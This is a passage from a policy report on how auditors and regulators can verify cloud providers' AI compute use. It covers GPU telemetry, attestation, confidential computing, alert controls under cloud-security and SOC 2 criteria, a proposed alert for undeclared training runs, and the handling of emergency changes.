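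Finally, the operator can edit its own logs. The staff who write the gateway's filtering rules need permission to discard data, which also lets them discard inconvenient data. They could also insert false readings. Rahman and Tajdari concede that their method of monitoring an operator works only if the hardware prevents anyone from tampering with the counters or injecting false readings, which software alone cannot guarantee. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs provide little trusted telemetry and that a well-resourced adversary can modify them or imitate them in software.

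### What an auditor can test

An auditor can check retention by asking for the readings from one named machine on a date eleven months ago. The level of detail in those readings shows what the gateway discarded. Checking for most of the other weaknesses requires comparing two sets of records.

**Clocks.** Nvidia's design uses timestamps and identifiers to match records from different systems, so clocks that disagree make every later comparison unreliable. If two clocks differ by ten minutes, for example, a job can appear to run on machines the customer had already returned. To check the clocks, the auditor can choose an event that several systems should have recorded, such as a server restart, and compare its times in the server's event log, the switch log and the telemetry. Matching times don't prove that the records are free of falsification.

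To measure coverage, the auditor compares the number of machines that reported telemetry each hour with the equipment inventory, which has already been checked against purchase records. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight to a node has 12,500 nodes. If only 12,100 reported, 400 nodes containing 3,200 GPUs are unaccounted for. Some will be under repair and should have repair tickets. For the rest, the auditor can check the switch logs. A machine that sent no telemetry but exchanged large amounts of data with neighbouring machines was almost certainly in use. Checking the switch logs is the best test when a customer has switched off the telemetry agent.

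**Access rights.** The auditor lists everyone who can change the agent's settings, edit the gateway's rules or delete stored logs. Ideally, the people who run the clusters cannot alter the archive. The auditor can test this by having an ordinary administrator try to delete a dummy record, then checking that the attempt failed and was logged. The test doesn't cover the few senior administrators who can override the restrictions, or two people who collude.

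**Electricity and billing.** Electricity bills can reveal large gaps in accelerator telemetry. Ten thousand accelerators drawing 1,000 watts each would use 7,200 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the telemetry for a quarter of them disappeared, the chip readings would total only 5,400 megawatt-hours, but the bill would still include the missing 1,800, along with the energy for cooling and other equipment. The electricity supplier also has no stake in the provider's customers. Hiding 1% of the chips would leave a gap of only 72 megawatt-hours, which could easily be smaller than the uncertainty in cooling energy.

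Relabelling doesn't change the electricity bill, but customer invoices and payments can expose it, because a provider is unlikely to give away 720,000 chip-hours and the customer has its own copy of the invoice. If the provider's own AI team used the chips, there may be no invoice to check.

Rahman and Tajdari did a small version of the electricity check, comparing a GPU's reported power draw with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The timestamps matched to within half a second. An auditor could do the same on a sample of racks with a portable meter. None of these tests would reliably catch an operator that falsified its telemetry, allocation records and switch logs so that they agreed with each other, but doing so for months across thousands of machines would take many people and leave many chances for a mistake.

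### Logs that nobody can rewrite

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. One way to build it is to give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an entry from March would alter its hash and every hash after it, so an auditor who had received the latest hash at the end of each month could detect the change. Storage services also offer write-once settings that block deletion until a chosen date.

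The technique is cheap and available now, and it guards against an operator editing its logs after the fact. It doesn't help if the readings were false when they arrived, or if the agent was off and sent none. An auditor would need to check the telemetry archive's own settings, because a provider may protect its security logs this way and leave chip readings in ordinary storage.

### Remote attestation

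In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement about its identity and software state, and others can check that statement. Nvidia builds a secret key into each supported GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. On request, it measures its firmware and settings and signs the measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia. A verifier passes or fails the GPU by comparing these measurements with the values Nvidia has published for approved versions.

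In 2026 Nvidia included attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service, according to its announcement. An open-source agent on each machine collects telemetry and requests attestation, and Nvidia's servers check the results daily or on demand. The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so a data centre full of H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, would be monitored without integrity checks.

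A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip was running approved firmware when the check took place. An auditor could compare the list of passing chips with the inventory, which would make it harder for a provider to invent machines or substitute other hardware. But the result doesn't show which customer used the chip, what job it ran or how many operations it performed, and it covers only the chips that took part. Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* describes the service as opt-in and installed by the customer. Tom's Hardware reported that the software can also show where a chip is, but noted that smugglers can choose not to install it.

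Attesting the firmware also does not attest the telemetry. The signature covers the chip's software state, but the power and usage figures pass through an agent on a machine the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the attested monitoring firmware needed to close this gap does not yet exist, and that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computing.

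### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects code and data while they are in use, even from the company that owns the machine. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a program normally has to decrypt it in memory, where the machine's owner could read it. With confidential computing, the customer's work runs in a sealed virtual machine, and the processor blocks the owner from accessing its memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how to extend this protection to a GPU. The driver in the sealed machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret key and encrypt the data that passes between them. The customer checks the GPU's attestation before starting work.

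Heim and colleagues saw this as a possible way to verify details that providers could not otherwise learn. A customer could prove to a regulator that it had run a certain safety test, or had not trained on a certain dataset, without handing over the model. They added that nobody had fully validated the idea in commercial use.

The same protection also limits what the provider can see. Nvidia's full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. The GPU also lets the baseboard management controller read only the card's general health, which removes one of the few sources of information a provider had on a machine it did not control. A development mode keeps the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes (2025). A customer therefore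 can't offer an overseer both detailed counters and a valid production attestation.

Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists what the operator of a confidential service can still collect, including each node's health and firmware state and whether the GPU is in confidential mode. The operator can also collect GPU utilisation, but that figure comes from inside the sealed machine, where the customer's side decides what to report. The security log records each attestation decision, with the time, the workload's identity and a fingerprint of the software image. An overseer could use these records to show that the same approved software started on each machine, provided somebody had examined the software beforehand. Allocation hours, electricity use and the volume of network traffic remain visible from outside.

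GPU confidential computing is available, but until recently it didn't suit large training runs. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, it supported one GPU per sealed machine, or eight in one type of Hopper server. It did not support GPUDirect RDMA, which large clusters use to move data quickly between GPUs in different machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated in April 2026 that GPU confidential computing did not yet support jobs on more than one GPU. This overlooked the eight-GPU option, but the paper's main point, that the technology could not cover a frontier run, was correct.

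Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, raises the limit to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia's product page. Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by July 2026, but that doesn't mean customers were using the confidential mode. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* names eleven providers adopting the system, including CoreWeave and Azure but not Google Cloud or Oracle. A run on 100,000 GPUs would fill almost 1,400 racks, and someone would have to combine the evidence from all of them.

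Nvidia designed GPU confidential computing to protect customers from a curious or compromised provider, and does not claim that it stops sophisticated physical attacks. This limits its value for oversight, because a provider that wanted to deceive a regulator would have the chips in its own building and plenty of time to attack them. The design is also hard for outsiders to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Le, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers can switch the feature on easily, but that the proprietary systems underneath are complex.

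### Reporting built into the chip

A more ambitious approach is to have the chip measure its own work and sign the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could report how much computing a training run used, how the cluster was connected and where the chips were. It suggests encrypting the links between chips so that the hardware could prove which accelerators were able to work together. This would help show whether two accounts were running one job.

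*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs for counting operations. The cheapest reuses the performance counters already on the chip, but firmware can access them and Nvidia didn't design them to resist tampering. The second adds thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which allows a limited amount of computing before it needs a new authorisation. The third puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it checks everything that goes in or out. Nobody has measured how much this last design would slow the chip down.

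A signed count would solve the problem of operators editing their logs, as long as the chip resisted physical attack. An overseer would still need other records to tell which customer and job the operations belonged to. Chip owners would also want assurance that the reports did not leak trade secrets. None of these designs is in use. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips were in service.

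### Meters outside the chip

An outside sensor could be ready sooner because it works with existing chips and sends its readings directly to the overseer. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using a passive meter on a data centre's power supply to provide evidence that doesn't require trust in the operator, though it tests the idea on simulated data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a coil to measure the current supplied to a real GPU.

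Kimpson's monitor interprets the sensor readings by learning from a reference recording what permitted work looks like, and it raises an alarm when the current no longer fits. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and miss it from then on. It can do so without raising false alarms on permitted work, which might have revealed the mistake. An auditor who used such a sensor would have to supervise the reference recording as carefully as the sensor itself.

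## Whether alerts detect departures from the approved state

Archived telemetry helps an investigator after a training run has ended. To question a run in progress, an overseer needs an alert, an automatic message that monitoring software sends to staff when a measurement departs from its baseline. Providers already use alerts widely and auditors test them, but existing alerts mostly concern faulty equipment and intruders.

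### How an alert works

A baseline can be an approved configuration, such as a particular driver version on every machine. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* describes the upkeep this requires in a confidential computing service. A new driver or new firmware changes the evidence a machine produces during attestation, so the operator has to check that NVIDIA supports the new version and then update the reference values. Machines running approved software will fail the check if the operator forgets this update. An auditor also needs to know who can edit the baseline, because if someone changes the reference values to match an unapproved driver, machines running it will pass without triggering an alert.

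A baseline can also be a normal pattern of behaviour. Suppose a group of GPUs usually completes a standard test calculation at a steady speed. The provider sets an alert for when the speed stays below 85% of that level for 15 minutes, so a ten-minute dip doesn't trigger it. When the alert triggers, the software messages the network engineer on call, then contacts a manager if the engineer doesn't acknowledge the message within ten minutes. The engineer finds a faulty cable, replaces it and closes the alert with a note of the cause.

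Each stage can fail separately. The threshold may be too loose, the message may go to someone who has left the company, or the engineer may close the alert without looking for the cause. An auditor who confirms only that an alert exists has checked very little of the process.

### Auditing CCC-07

The AICM control CCC-07 requires a provider to have detection measures "with proactive notification" when changes deviate from the baseline. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for testing the control start with interviews of the monitoring and operations staff. The auditor asks what they monitor, where they set the thresholds, who receives each notification and how they escalate serious problems. The auditor also reads the response playbooks, written instructions for handling faults such as network congestion or an incompatible driver.

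The auditor next inventories the monitoring systems. A large provider may have separate systems for chip telemetry, storage, the network, the scheduler, driver versions and spare capacity. The auditor compares their coverage with the inventory of AI equipment and checks that it extends to every region and type of service. Telemetry collection and alert coverage need separate checks, because a machine can send readings to the archive without any alert rule applying to them. A new region might report telemetry from its first day but have no working alerts for two months.

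The auditor then examines the alert settings. For accelerators, these should cover calculation rate, memory bandwidth, power, temperature and errors. The guidelines also include network delays, waiting times for chips and whether the scheduler enforces quotas accurately. The Alliance expects thresholds to vary with equipment type, cost and hardware generation, and alerts to become more urgent as a problem persists. It also lists baselines adjusted for season and workload, and different sensitivity for different customer tiers.

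The Alliance recommends controlled tests where the provider deliberately creates a problem, because reading the settings can't establish that the alerts work. Staff might run an artificial load on some accelerators, simulate network congestion or install a driver incompatible with the hardware. The auditor checks that an alert fires in time, has the right severity, identifies the affected equipment and reaches the right team.

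For the GPU example above, the provider could take a few machines out of customer service and slow them down at 2:00 a.m. The alert should arrive at about 2:15. If it arrives at 3:40, the software is processing readings too slowly or the message was misrouted. The Alliance sets no time limit and refers only to "expected timeframes", so in practice the auditor holds the provider to its own target. The result applies only to the fault and machines tested. The evidence is stronger if the auditor chooses the machines, includes several hardware generations and does not warn the engineers on call.

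Finally, the auditor reviews past incidents to see how long staff took to detect and fix each one. The list of incidents contains only problems that somebody noticed, so it may leave out alerts that everyone ignored.

### What a healthy training run looks like

The tests in CCC-07 are designed to find slow chips, congested networks and driver faults. They do not check whether a customer has started a training run that it should have reported.

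Suppose a customer trains a model on 20,000 accelerators for two months without telling the government. If the job goes well, the chips stay busy, temperatures and network traffic stay normal, and the customer stays within its quota, so every reading matches the baseline. The run would trigger an alert only if some equipment failed, and the engineer who responded would fix the equipment and close the alert.

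Some of the recommended refinements would make such a run even less visible. With a baseline that adjusts to the workload, two months of heavy training would soon count as normal for that customer. Varying alert sensitivity by tier could also weaken oversight if a provider used it to spare its largest customers unnecessary messages, since those customers are the most likely to cross a compute threshold.

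CCC-07 already covers calculation rate, chip allocation and quota enforcement. Those records could support a different alert if the provider wrote a rule that compares them with a legal obligation.

### What the logging controls and SOC 2 add

The logging and monitoring part of the same guidelines deals more with security. Under LOG-03, the auditor checks for alerts about events such as unauthorised access, hardware tampering and one customer breaking into another's environment. LOG-05 is more useful for oversight because it requires a provider to define normal patterns of use, detect departures from them and act on what it finds. The examples of high-risk activity in LOG-05 include "abnormal resource consumption".

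LOG-05 compares customers with their own past use, so it could cover a sudden large training run. If an account that normally rents eight GPUs takes 5,000 overnight, an alert should fire, since someone may have stolen the customer's password. But a developer that has held 50,000 GPUs for a year could start a record-breaking run without any abnormal consumption. A compute threshold, by contrast, is the same for every customer.

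LOG-14 covers failures of the monitoring system, such as dropped records. Someone responsible must hear about a failure immediately, and the software should escalate the alert if nobody acknowledges it. LOG-01 and LOG-02 add safeguards against people disabling or altering the logs. LOG-16 is meant to cover the monitoring of AI models' outputs. Its audit steps describe clock synchronisation instead, apparently because of an editing mistake, so an auditor who followed them literally would test the wrong thing.

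HRS-15, on acceptable use of AI, is the closest the guidelines come to addressing what customers train. One of its examples is a policy against using GPUs to train models that break the law. The auditor checks that the provider enforces its policy, but the suggested methods, such as flagging excessive automated requests, would not detect a training run.

For SOC 2, AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lists "points of focus", or important characteristics, under each criterion. Those under CC7.1 include tools that detect unauthorised changes to critical files and procedures for finding unknown components. These fill a gap in CCC-07, whose tests mostly concern performance and could miss a change that does not reduce it. The procedures could also help an overseer find accelerators that someone connected without adding them to the inventory.

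The points of focus for CC7.2, the criterion on anomalies, include detecting unauthorised actions by authorised staff, which matters if a provider employee is hiding a run. They also include management monitoring whether the detection tools work. Under CC7.3, the provider evaluates each security event against its own objectives, so an undeclared run would matter only if those objectives included obeying a reporting law.

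AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but kept the 2017 criteria. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, which maps the criteria to the SP 800-53 catalogue, still used the 2022 text in November 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a larger revision, now in draft, that adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning and several other AI risks. None of the topics it lists concerns how much computing a customer uses. AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, so a government that wanted a point of focus on computing use could still propose one. If AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027.

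### An alert for undeclared training runs

Suppose a law required developers to file a declaration with their cloud provider before any training run above 10^25 operations. A simple alert would fire when one customer held more than 10,000 linked accelerators for more than seven days with no declaration on file. "Linked" means joined by a network fast enough for the accelerators to work together on one job.

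If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, 10,000 chips need at least 11.6 days to reach 10^25 operations, so the alert would arrive in time. But 100,000 chips could pass 10^25 in 28 hours and perform up to 6×10^25 operations before the alert fired. A customer with 9,900 chips would never trigger the alert, and neither would a customer that gave back a few thousand chips for an hour every sixth day, because that would restart the seven-day count.

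A better rule would add up chip-days, the number of accelerators multiplied by the days the customer holds them. The alert could fire at 50,000 chip-days within any 90-day period, or about 4.3×10^24 operations at full speed. A customer with 10,000 chips would reach that total after five days and one with 100,000 after twelve hours. Short breaks would no longer reset the count. A customer with 500 chips would never trigger the alert, but would need at least 231 days to reach 10^25 operations. Faster chips would have to count for more, much as thresholds under CCC-07 are expected to vary by hardware generation.

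The alert needs four sets of records:

- the scheduler's record of which account held which chips, and when
- the equipment inventory, including which chips share a fast network
- a customer register that groups accounts by the company that owns them
- the file of declarations, with the dates and accounts each one covers

A provider that follows the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines should already have much of this. LOG-07 lists the allocation of computing resources as an event to log, and LOG-15 calls for records of the customer's identity, the time and the resources allocated. The declarations file would be new. Grouping accounts by owner would probably take the most work, since a developer can use subsidiaries and resellers.

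This alert doesn't use chip telemetry, so a customer can't avoid it by switching off the monitoring agent. But it also fires for customers who use their chips for inference or leave them idle. A provider could reduce unnecessary alerts by letting customers declare long-term inference in advance, though it would then need a way to check those declarations.

A compliance officer outside the sales and cluster operations teams should handle the alert, because sales staff benefit from keeping the customer happy and operations staff may be able to edit the allocation records. The same officer should handle alerts about the provider's own AI teams, with no exemption for internal use.

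A workable escalation path might be:

1. Within one hour, the analyst on duty acknowledges the alert and looks for simple errors, such as a declaration filed under a subsidiary's name.
2. Within four hours, the analyst asks the customer for a declaration or a written explanation of the work.
3. If the customer has given no adequate answer after twelve hours, the head of compliance refers the case to the regulator.
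4. A second person approves the closure, and the record states whether the customer filed a declaration, the data were wrong, the work was something else or the regulator took over.

The twelve-hour limit is based on how quickly a large customer could reach 10^25 operations. One with 100,000 chips would trigger the alert after twelve hours and could reach that total about sixteen hours later. Real jobs run below full speed, which leaves more time, but a slow response to an alert on a Saturday night could still use up most of it. Large customers usually reserve chips in advance, so the provider could apply the same rule to reservations and ask for the declaration before the run starts. The law would have to specify whether the provider should also suspend an undeclared run, because stopping a lawful one by mistake could be very costly for the customer.

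### Testing the oversight alert

An auditor couldn't reasonably test this alert with a real load, because triggering it would take 50,000 chip-days (1.2 million chip-hours) on expensive equipment. A small live test can check most of the alert's path instead. The provider applies a copy of the rule to a test account, with the threshold set at eight chip-hours, and the auditor holds eight GPUs for slightly more than an hour. If the message reaches the analyst on duty, the connections between the scheduler, the alert software and the analyst work.

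That test doesn't check the real threshold or the more complicated parts of the rule. To check those, the auditor can feed invented allocation records into a copy of the alert software that uses the live settings. A useful set of test cases includes some that should trigger the alert and at least one that shouldn't.

| Invented case | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
| --- | --- | --- |
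| 49,000 chip-days, no declaration | No alert | The live threshold is lower than the written policy |
| 51,000 chip-days, no declaration | Alert | The live threshold is higher than the written policy |
| 30,000 chip-days in each of two accounts with one owner | Alert | The software treats each account as a separate customer |
| 51,000 chip-days with a two-day break | Alert | A break resets the count |
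| 51,000 chip-days and a declaration that has expired | Alert | The software checks that a declaration exists but ignores its dates |
| 51,000 chip-days labelled "internal testing" | Alert | Someone has exempted the provider's own teams |

In the most informative test, the auditor takes a year of the provider's allocation records, independently calculates which customers exceeded 50,000 chip-days, and compares the result with the alert log. If 14 customers exceeded that threshold and nine of them had valid declarations, the log should contain five alerts. If it contains only four, the provider has to explain the missing one.

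This comparison is only as good as the allocation records, and it misses a run that a developer splits among several providers.

### Suppressed alerts, raised thresholds and unanswered alarms

Engineers often have good reasons to suppress alerts. If they take 500 machines down for maintenance, hundreds of useless alerts could hide a real problem elsewhere, so they silence alerts from those machines for the night. CC7.2 includes filtering among its points of focus. Silencing alerts is dangerous when it covers too many machines or has no end date. Engineers may also switch monitoring off during an emergency change and forget to switch it on again.

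To find suppressed alerts, the auditor asks for every silence created during the audit period, with its author, reason, scope and end date, and compares the list with maintenance tickets. A silence without a matching ticket needs an explanation. Someone could delete a silence from the list afterwards, so the auditor should also use the original readings to recalculate which alerts should have fired. Staff can quickly detect a complete failure of the alert system if the software sends a regular test message, such as one every hour, and a separate system raises an alarm when the message fails to arrive.

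Raised thresholds are harder to judge because the Cloud Security Alliance expects providers to review their thresholds periodically under LOG-03 and LOG-05, so a change is often a sign that the control is working. The auditor can compare the settings at the start and end of the period and look for the approval of each change. CCC-02 helps because it includes alert thresholds in the documentation auditors check for each sampled infrastructure change. If the stated reason is vague, such as "reduce noise", the auditor can apply the old threshold to records made after the change and see which alerts the change removed. For example, if a provider raised the oversight threshold from 50,000 to 120,000 chip-days in March, the auditor can list every customer that fell between the two figures afterwards and check whether each had a declaration.

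Recalculating old alerts requires the original data. An archive of hourly averages can't show whether a chip stayed below its threshold for 15 minutes, so the auditor may be unable to reconstruct equipment alerts. The oversight alert is easier to reconstruct because it depends on allocation records, which take up far less space than telemetry and which the provider already needs for billing.

The best evidence of unanswered alerts is the alert software's record of when it sent each message and when someone acknowledged, escalated and closed it. The auditor should start from the full list of alerts, because incident reports would miss the ones nobody followed up. Software can calculate the response time for every alert in the year, so the auditor does not need to rely on a small sample for this. The auditor can also compare the recipients with the staff rota to find messages going to an abandoned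 mailbox or a former employee.

An analyst can acknowledge an alert quickly without investigating it. Someone who closed 200 alerts in the same minute almost certainly didn't examine each one. For the oversight alert, the auditor can read each closing note and ask for the document that supports it. A note that reads "customer confirmed, no action needed", with no declaration or explanation attached, would be a test deviation even if the analyst had responded within the hour.

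## Emergency changes made outside normal approval

Normal approval can be slow. OVHcloud's change board, for example, meets once a week. Some faults would do harm if left that long, so providers also allow emergency change exceptions, which are changes to live systems made outside the normal approval steps. One or two people can then alter a cluster at short notice, including the quotas, firmware and logs that an overseer relies on.

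### Why large clusters need fast changes

Faults are routine in large training runs. The accelerators usually work in step, so one failed chip stops the whole job until someone replaces it and the job restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,384 H100s over 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused 78% of them.

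Meta has since published figures for a larger job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, or about nine a day at eight GPUs per server. Hardware again caused 78% of them. Faulty GPU memory was now the top cause, at 22.9%, while faults in the GPU's computing circuits, previously the top cause, had fallen to 7.4%.

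For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, cites a lower estimate of one every 30 minutes, which matches the Llama 3 rate scaled up in proportion. Restarting a job of that size took Meta up to ten minutes, which would leave eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Meta's engineers now restart only the group of GPUs that contains the fault, which raises that share to 80%.

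Few of these failures need an emergency change. Software replaces the faulty server with a spare, under a rule approved long before. An emergency is more likely when one defect affects many machines. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that forced storage drives into read-only mode. Meta's software could remove the affected servers, but a provider with the same bug on thousands of drives might run out of spares and have to update the firmware quickly.

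Security flaws are another common reason for rushed changes, and AI models now find them much faster than people did. In November 2026, a series of outages hit US companies and government agencies. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence ruled out cyberattacks and blamed the much larger scale of patching. That may not explain every case, since the Federal Aviation Administration traced its own outage to a router. Still, a security specialist quoted in *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) said that "we don't always have time to fully test every update".

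### One emergency change from start to finish

Suppose a customer is using its full quota of 10,000 GPUs to train a model when a firmware bug disables the drives in 100 nodes containing 800 of those GPUs. The provider has spare nodes, but the broken ones still count towards the quota, so the customer can't use the spares until someone raises the quota.

| Stage | Time | What happens | Record it leaves |
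| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Saturday, 02:10 | An alert reports that the drives have become read-only and the job has stopped | Alert log and incident ticket |
| Justification | 02:25 | The engineer on call writes that the customer needs 800 replacement GPUs during repairs | Emergency change ticket |
| Spoken approval | 02:40 | The duty manager agrees by phone to a three-day increase | Phone record, and perhaps a note in the ticket |
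| Implementation | 02:45 | The engineer raises the quota from 10,000 to 10,800 | Quota system log |
| Retroactive approval | 09:30 | The duty manager signs the ticket | Signature with its time |
| Expiry and rollback | Tuesday, 02:45 | Software returns the quota to 10,000, and the scheduler takes back the extra GPUs | Quota and scheduler logs |
| Review | Thursday | Managers who weren't involved check the reason and the result | Review notes |

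The manager signed at 09:30, almost seven hours after the change. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts retroactive approval in emergencies, and this signature confirms a decision the manager had already made by phone. A retroactive signature is much weaker evidence if nobody senior agreed beforehand, because the manager can no longer prevent the change and refusing to sign means accusing a colleague who may have kept the customer's job from failing. An auditor can ask how many retroactive requests managers refused during the year, and what happened after each refusal. If there were 400 requests and managers signed them all, most within a minute of opening the ticket, the signatures prove very little. The Alliance sets no deadline for signing, so the auditor has to use the provider's own.

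Failing to reverse an emergency increase in capacity could matter more than approving it late. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations per second, 800 of them running at full speed would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 145 days. A customer given 800 extra GPUs for three days could therefore reach the threshold with them in about five months if nobody reversed the change.

Expiry can also cause problems. A review by Azure (2026), Microsoft's cloud service, describes a temporary restriction that paused software updates on a group of network gateways. When the restriction expired on 30 September 2026, a large number of updates resumed at almost the same time. An earlier change had slowed a system that the gateways shared, and the extra load overwhelmed it. Networking services in more than 30 regions had problems over the next six hours. An auditor who checked only that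 the restriction had ended would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft now plans to resume paused updates in stages.

Temporary configurations can also be risky. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data centre in its London region was running on one of its two main power feeds during repairs in October 2026. That feed failed, and a configuration error kept the backup generators from starting. The disruption lasted about six hours. Google has since introduced higher-level approval for data centre configurations that depart from its standard designs.

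### Testing emergency changes under CCC-08

AICM control CCC-08 requires a provider to have a procedure for managing exceptions, including emergencies, when it changes its systems. In SOC 2 reports, "exception" usually means a deviation found in testing, so the word can mean either a permitted departure from the normal process or a failed control.

The auditor begins by interviewing infrastructure managers, hardware engineers and data centre managers. The Cloud Security Alliance expects the provider's policy to define what counts as an emergency and who can approve a change at each level of severity. Examples in the Alliance's guidelines include urgent firmware updates, extra capacity, the reallocation of GPUs or TPUs and emergency quota changes. A compute regulator would worry about similar changes. The auditor should look for vague wording in the policy, such as "urgent business need",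 which could let a sales manager treat a large customer's request as an emergency.

Next, the auditor obtains the full inventory of exceptions, including retroactive ones and unplanned maintenance. To check that it is complete, the auditor compares it with:

- monitoring alerts and change tickets
- incident and escalation records
- service status reports and notices to customers
- post-incident reviews and risk registers

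In the quota example, the 02:10 alert and the incident ticket should both lead the auditor to the emergency change. If that change isn't in the inventory, the auditor has found a gap.

Most of these sources exist because something visibly went wrong. An engineer who gives a favoured customer 2,000 extra GPUs during a quiet period may cause no alert, incident or complaint. The auditor has to find that change by starting from the quota and scheduler logs and looking for matching tickets, as in the forward test for ordinary changes. *Checks We Perform*, the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice's list of its own tests, includes a similar comparison between tickets and system changes under CC8.1.

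Staff can also make emergency changes through "break-glass" accounts, which give them powerful access when the usual login or approval system is unavailable. Every use should match an emergency ticket. The Cloud Security Alliance lists emergency access procedures under CCC-04, but that control mainly concerns what customers can change. For the provider's own staff, the Alliance refers auditors to a separate report such as SOC 2.

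The auditor then selects a sample that varies by type of change, equipment affected, customer impact, approval level, timeframe and reason. The guidelines don't specify a sample size. An auditor interested in reliability would choose changes that harmed many customers, but an overseer would also want some that harmed none, because a customer who receives extra accelerators has no reason to complain.

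For each change in the sample, the auditor tests the whole life cycle. Applied to the quota increase, the test has four parts:

1. **Justification.** The ticket should explain the urgency, cite the alert and consider alternatives. One alternative was to stop counting the broken nodes towards the quota, which would have avoided raising it at all.
2. **Approval.** The duty manager must have had authority to approve an increase of this size, and the ticket should state the three-day limit.
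3. **Implementation.** The quota log should show that the engineer raised this customer's quota by 800 and changed nothing else. If the engineer typed 18,000 by mistake, the ticket would still look correct.
4. **Closure.** The quota should have returned to 10,000 on Tuesday, and staff should have checked the result and recorded any lessons.

Finally, the auditor examines how the provider tracks exceptions as a group. The provider should have a central register with expiry dates, regular reports to senior managers and some analysis of recurring problems. The Alliance treats a fall in emergency changes as a sign of improvement. A rise could mean that staff are using the emergency route to avoid paperwork, though in 2026 it could equally mean that AI tools have found more flaws to patch.

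### Emergency changes under SOC 2

The CC8.1 criterion covers both ordinary and emergency changes, and AICPA's points of focus include a process for urgent changes. Because providers write their own controls, one might require a signature within 24 hours and another within five working days, and both could pass.

*Emergency Changes* (Kiel, 2024) sets out an auditor's view of how providers should control these changes. The provider should define emergencies clearly enough to prevent misuse of the label, and a designated senior person should approve each change. Staff should record the reason for each change and its details, and someone should review every change afterwards. The provider should also restrict and log privileged access. Kiel recommends that different people approve and implement the change "where possible", which is a realistic qualification because only one engineer may be available.

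CCC-08 is more specific than CC8.1. It calls for a separate inventory of emergency changes and a record of when temporary approvals expire, and it explicitly mentions accelerator reallocations. But an overseer is more likely to find a SOC 2 report, which covers CC8.1.

A reader of that report should check whether the auditor sampled emergency changes separately. Suppose a provider made 40,000 changes in a year, of which 1,200 were emergencies. A random sample of 60 of those changes would contain about two emergency changes on average, and about 16% of such samples would contain none. The provider could then receive a clean result for change management even though the auditor examined no emergency changes.

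### What the records can and cannot show

An emergency change takes effect before anyone has fully reviewed it, so someone could use one to hide a training run or start one early. An engineer could move accelerators from a pool of spares to a customer and label the move as a repair. New firmware could change what the chips report, although attestation should detect an unapproved version on the GPUs it covers.

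Switching off logging could be the most damaging emergency change. If a provider did so from Friday evening to Monday morning (about 60 hours), 100,000 chips could perform up to 2×10^25 operations. The allocation records might still identify the customer, but there would be no chip readings for the run. An emergency change that disables logging should therefore need a second approver, even at night, and expire within hours.

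Emergency powers can also help an overseer. NVIDIA describes an "emergency disablement" for confidential computing services, which stops the system from releasing the keys a protected workload needs. NVIDIA says it should have documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. A provider could use it to block a suspicious job, but only if the job depends on those keys.

If the provider protects its logs from later editing, an auditor can use them to establish who approved an emergency change and when, whether approval came before or after the change, which machines were affected, and whether the change expired on time. These facts help reconstruct a training run. For example, if an overseer finds that a customer exceeded its normal quota for three weeks, the overseer can identify who allowed it.

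It's much harder to tell whether the emergency was real. With a failure every 18 minutes, anyone planning an improper change would rarely wait long for a genuine fault to cite, so the auditor should check whether the change fits the fault. Losing 800 GPUs justifies about 800 replacements for the customer who lost them, but an increase of 8,000 would need another explanation. The auditor can also check that the alert came before the ticket and that technicians later repaired the machines. These checks wouldn't expose someone who caused a fault deliberately.

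Changes missing from every log are even harder to detect, because the forward test starts from the logs. An engineer with emergency access may be able to delete the entries.

### Changes that skipped a staged rollout

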